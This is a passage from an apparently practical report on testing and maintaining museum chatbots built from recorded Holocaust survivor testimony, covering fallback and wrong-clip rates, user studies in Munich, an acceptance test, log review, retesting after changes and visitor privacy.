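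The 2015 test implied that a recorded answer existed for about six in seven of the questions that triggered a fallback. In the museums, the share was fewer than one in four in Illinois and about one in eight in Washington. If a museum's own logs show similar figures, asking visitors to rephrase will often waste their time, and the notice with suggested questions should appear after the first failure instead of the second.

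However, the coding may exaggerate the change. Lycan did all of it herself. To call a fallback correct, she had to be sure that none of more than 1,600 clips fitted the question, and if she overlooked one that did, she would count a missed answer as a correct fallback. She also worked from the speech recogniser's text, not the audio, so a fallback could look correct if the recogniser had garbled an answerable question.

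A bigger gap in the data is that Lycan checked whether a fitting clip existed only when the system had given a fallback. When it played a wrong clip, she did not record whether a better one was available, so we cannot tell how many of the 448 wrong clips in Washington were played in response to unanswerable questions. The system may have recognised anywhere from 35% of unanswerable questions, if all 448 clips were responses to such questions, to 100%, if none were. A team coding its own logs can avoid this problem by noting for every exchange whether a fitting clip existed.

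### What users noticed in Munich

LMU Munich's studies of the LediZ recordings relied on users' judgements instead of an annotator's. In February and March 2020, Kolb and Kranzlmüller had 46 people aged 13 to 63 question Abba Naor's recordings for about half an hour and then fill in a questionnaire. They judged that 63% of the answers fitted their questions, while the project's target was at least 90%. Only 15% of the participants were satisfied with the answers, 22% were dissatisfied and the rest were neutral.

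That 63% isn't directly comparable with the figures from Gutter's system, because a user who gets a fallback may well count it as a poor answer even if no recording fitted. Users' opinions still matter, because participants who got more fitting answers were also more in favour of offering the recordings widely. About 70% of those who ranked the system's features put a large pool of answers first, far ahead of the 3D effect.

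The participants had received a printed summary of Naor's life. Several said they would have preferred to hear him tell his story first, partly because it would have given them ideas for questions. The team's later experiments began with a 12-minute account by the survivor.

*Effects of Visual Modality on Conversations with Interactive Digital Testimonies* (Kolb, Maiolo and colleagues, 2025) reports two of these experiments, with recordings of Naor and Eva Umlauf. In one, 82 adults used either sound alone or sound with video, in person or online. In the other, 51 adults tried both flat and 3D video. Their preferences split almost evenly, and the 3D glasses strained their eyes. A museum with a limited budget would do better to spend it on more answers and better matching.

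The researchers were studying displays and did not count wrong clips, but participants brought them up in interviews and written comments. Wrong clips were the fault participants noticed most. They frustrated some people, and one person described laughing and then wondering whether that was acceptable given the subject. Participants were forgiving about fallbacks because they understood that recordings can't cover everything. These reactions support ranking a fallback above a wrong clip, though the evidence is only qualitative. The participants were adults, about half of them students, so a school class might react differently.

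One participant didn't mind getting an answer that didn't fit her question, but she wanted to know what Umlauf had been asked in the studio. A museum that stores the interviewer's original question with each clip could show it when a visitor presses a button. Kolb and colleagues warn that such text may distract from the witness, so it probably shouldn't appear every time.

People rated the recordings easier to talk to in person (4.6 on a five-point scale) than online (4.0), and online users who had only sound gave the lowest rating, 3.6. Without a picture, some couldn't tell whether the survivor had finished or was pausing to think. A team should therefore test each version it plans to offer.

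*Design Choices for Interactive Digital Testimonies to Preserve Conversations with Contemporary Witnesses* (Kolb, 2024) reports interviews with 26 people who had long experience of these systems, including survivors, developers and staff of six museums. At some museums, docents asked every question themselves and reworded the audience's suggestions. One docent described steering questions towards the content they considered important. Logs from such sessions record what docents chose to ask, so a museum that plans an unattended kiosk should not use them as the basis for approving the system.

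### An acceptance test

Before launch, the team should test the chatbot with five sets of questions and report the results for each. No testimony project has published such a test.

| Question set | Example for Gutter's recordings | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | "How did you meet your wife?" | Shares of right clips, wrong clips and missed answers |
| Close to a clip but unanswerable | "How did you find food in the ghetto?", if the only clip about food describes the time before it | Share that brings up a wrong clip |
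| Off-scope | "Who should I vote for?" | Share that brings up a clip, and share that gets the right refusal |
| Hostile | "Why do you lie about the camps?" | Share that the screener misses, and what the chatbot plays in each case |
| Fair but similar to hostile | "Why didn't the Jews fight back?" | Share that the screener flags, and share that gets a right clip |

Test questions should come from people who haven't seen the list of clips, or from the logs of a trial. Staff can make near-misses by removing every clip that fits a question, as described earlier. A group that includes children and people with different accents should read at least part of each set aloud into the museum's own microphone. Kolb's review of earlier research lists pitch, volume, accent and dialect among the factors that make speech recognition less reliable.

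Two people should judge the results separately and report how often they disagreed. One of them should know the history well enough to notice when an accurate clip gives a misleading impression.

#### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, of which 900 have a fitting clip and 100 should get no answer. One chatbot plays the right clip for 810 of the 900 but also plays a clip for all of the other 100. Another plays the right clip for only 720 of the 900 but correctly gives no answer to 90 of the other 100. Both are 81% accurate, but they would make very different exhibits, and the museum might reasonably choose either.

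There was a similar pattern in the museum logs. Gutter's system behaved correctly 79% of the time in Illinois and 76% in Washington, counting both right clips and correct fallbacks. Lycan and Artstein describe these rates as about the same, but visitors in Washington got a fitting answer noticeably less often.

Rare questions barely affect an overall score. If 20 questions in 1,000 are hostile, as in the earlier example, a chatbot could mishandle all of them and lower its score by only two percentage points.

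#### How much a clean result proves

If a chatbot fails with probability p on each question, and the questions are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n questions is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a chatbot makes no mistakes in n trials, the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate is roughly 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A chatbot with no mistakes in 300 trials could therefore still have a failure rate of about 1%. At that rate, a screener would wrongly flag about ten of every 1,000 fair questions. With only 20 clean trials, the true rate could be as high as 14%, using the exact formula.

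Thirty questions, each asked in ten wordings, don't count as 300 independent trials, because a chatbot that handles one wording correctly will probably handle the others too. The rule also covers only questions like those in the test. If staff write only crude insults for the hostile set, a perfect score doesn't show whether the chatbot can handle polite denial.

The museum should set a limit for each type of failure before it sees the results. Otherwise, a team that has already announced an opening date will be tempted to accept whatever the test finds.

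### Reading the logs

Staff at the USC Shoah Foundation and LediZ periodically review the logged questions and the answers that the software matched to them. For each question, a reviewer either confirms the match or assigns a different answer. According to Kolb, LediZ's matcher starts with the interviewers' questions and variations on them, then learns from closed tests, and continues to learn from the public for as long as the system runs.

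When reviewers link an unanswerable question to the nearest clip, the matcher learns to play that clip again. Reviewers who always look for the best clip can therefore make the system even more likely to answer questions it shouldn't. They need to be able to choose "none" so that the matcher learns to give a fallback.

#### Which exchanges to read

Staff have to read exchanges in which a clip played and everything appeared to go well, as well as the fallbacks, which the software has already identified. Reading only the fallbacks would have uncovered 50 of the 429 errors in Illinois and 36 of the 484 in Washington.

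Staff at a busy museum can't read every logged exchange, but they can estimate a wrong-clip rate of around 20% to within about six percentage points from a random sample of 200 exchanges a month. They can then add the exchanges most likely to have failed. Lycan and Artstein found that most repeated questions followed a fallback or an unsuitable clip, so software can pick out repeats for review. Some repeats won't indicate a failure, because docents also repeated questions after a good answer when they wanted a particular story. Staff should read every refusal and every question the screener flagged, at least until they know how often these are mistakes.

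They should also remove their own equipment checks from the logs before calculating anything. The most frequent remark in the Illinois sample was "Testing", which came up 24 times.

#### How often to review

No project has compared review schedules. A sensible start would be to read the logs daily for the first two weeks, when the most obvious faults will appear, then weekly, then monthly once error rates are steady. An election or a new war will change what visitors ask, so either is a reason for an extra review.

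#### What to fix

The right correction depends on what went wrong:

- If the recogniser misheard a name, staff can add the name to its vocabulary.
- If the matcher missed a fitting clip, they can link the question to it.
- If a clip gave a false impression, they should remove the link and add a note on what the clip is really about.
- If nobody recorded an answer and visitors keep asking, the team can film one while the witness is able, or have a historian write a note in the museum's name.
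- If the screener flagged a fair question, it can go into the screener's instructions as an example of what to allow.

Kolb warns that reviewers need to know the subject well. A second person should approve links to clips about beliefs or feelings.

The logs can also show which recordings never play. LediZ filmed different fallback replies for different causes of failure, but when Kolb wrote, its software could not choose between them. A list of unplayed clips would reveal such a problem within weeks.

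The findings should be shared with the people who run the exhibit. Some of the museum staff Kolb interviewed had no list of what the survivors had been asked and learned by trial and error. Colleagues at the same museum sometimes had conflicting ideas about which answers existed. A monthly summary of which questions work and which don't would help docents and improve the printed suggestions.

### Testing again after a change

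Each correction can affect other questions. NPCEditor, for example, averages over all the linked pairs, so a new link for one question slightly changes the scores for others. Staff should rerun the acceptance test after every batch of links and after any change to the threshold, the screener's instructions or the language model.

Testers should compare the results of the old and new versions question by question. If the new version corrects 12 answers and spoils 10, the total improves by two, but someone still needs to look at the 10 because one of them may answer a question that every school class asks.

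Changes can also come from a supplier. One of Kolb's interviewees recalled that the system suddenly stopped retrieving videos after a change to an outside service. A museum would notice that at once, but it might not notice if an updated language model returned "none" a little less often. If the supplier allows it, the team should stay on a fixed version of the model, test the new one before switching and keep the old one available. An automatic daily run of about 50 test questions would catch unannounced changes.

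LediZ uses one central matcher for all its sites, so a correction reaches every school and museum at the same time. A mistake would too, which is another reason to test updates before releasing them.

Test questions also become less useful once someone links them to their clips, because the matcher will probably get them right without having become any better at new questions. The team should keep the test set out of the training data and replace part of it each year with new questions from the logs.

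### The privacy of recorded visitors

The system in both American museums recorded what people said into the microphone, including remarks that were not questions. One Washington visitor gave her name and mentioned the three granddaughters who were with her. Kolb's interviewees said that some people told the recordings about their own traumas.

Many visitors are children. The Reflector's *Dimensions in Testimony* reports that the Virginia Holocaust Museum's theatre has had over 2,600 visitors, including more than 650 students, since it opened in November 2024. A moderator there repeats each question into the microphone, so the system doesn't need to record a child's voice. This is an advantage of docent-led use, provided the moderator leaves out names. Online visitors can type their questions, which also avoids recording their voices.

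The USC Shoah Foundation's published answers to common questions don't cover visitors' privacy. An ethics committee and data protection officers approved LMU's experiments, and the participants consented. Visitors who use a museum kiosk haven't signed a consent form, so a short sign beside the microphone should tell them that the system records questions, who reads them and when the museum deletes them. Anyone who objects should be able to type the question or have a docent ask it in the docent's own words.

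Reviewers need the audio only to check for speech recognition errors. The museum could delete it after 30 days and keep the text, with names removed and no record of which school was visiting. If an outside company turns the speech into text, as Google's service does for LediZ, the contract should prohibit the company from keeping the recordings or training its models on them.

Removing names can make it harder to help a child in danger. If a child tells the recording that someone at home is hurting her, a reviewer may read this a week later, in a log that no longer shows who she was or which class she came with. So the chatbot has to direct her to a trusted adult straight away, and it should alert a member of staff while she is still in the building. Before opening, the museum also needs to decide whom a reviewer should tell about such a message, and whether staff may keep details that identify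 the child.
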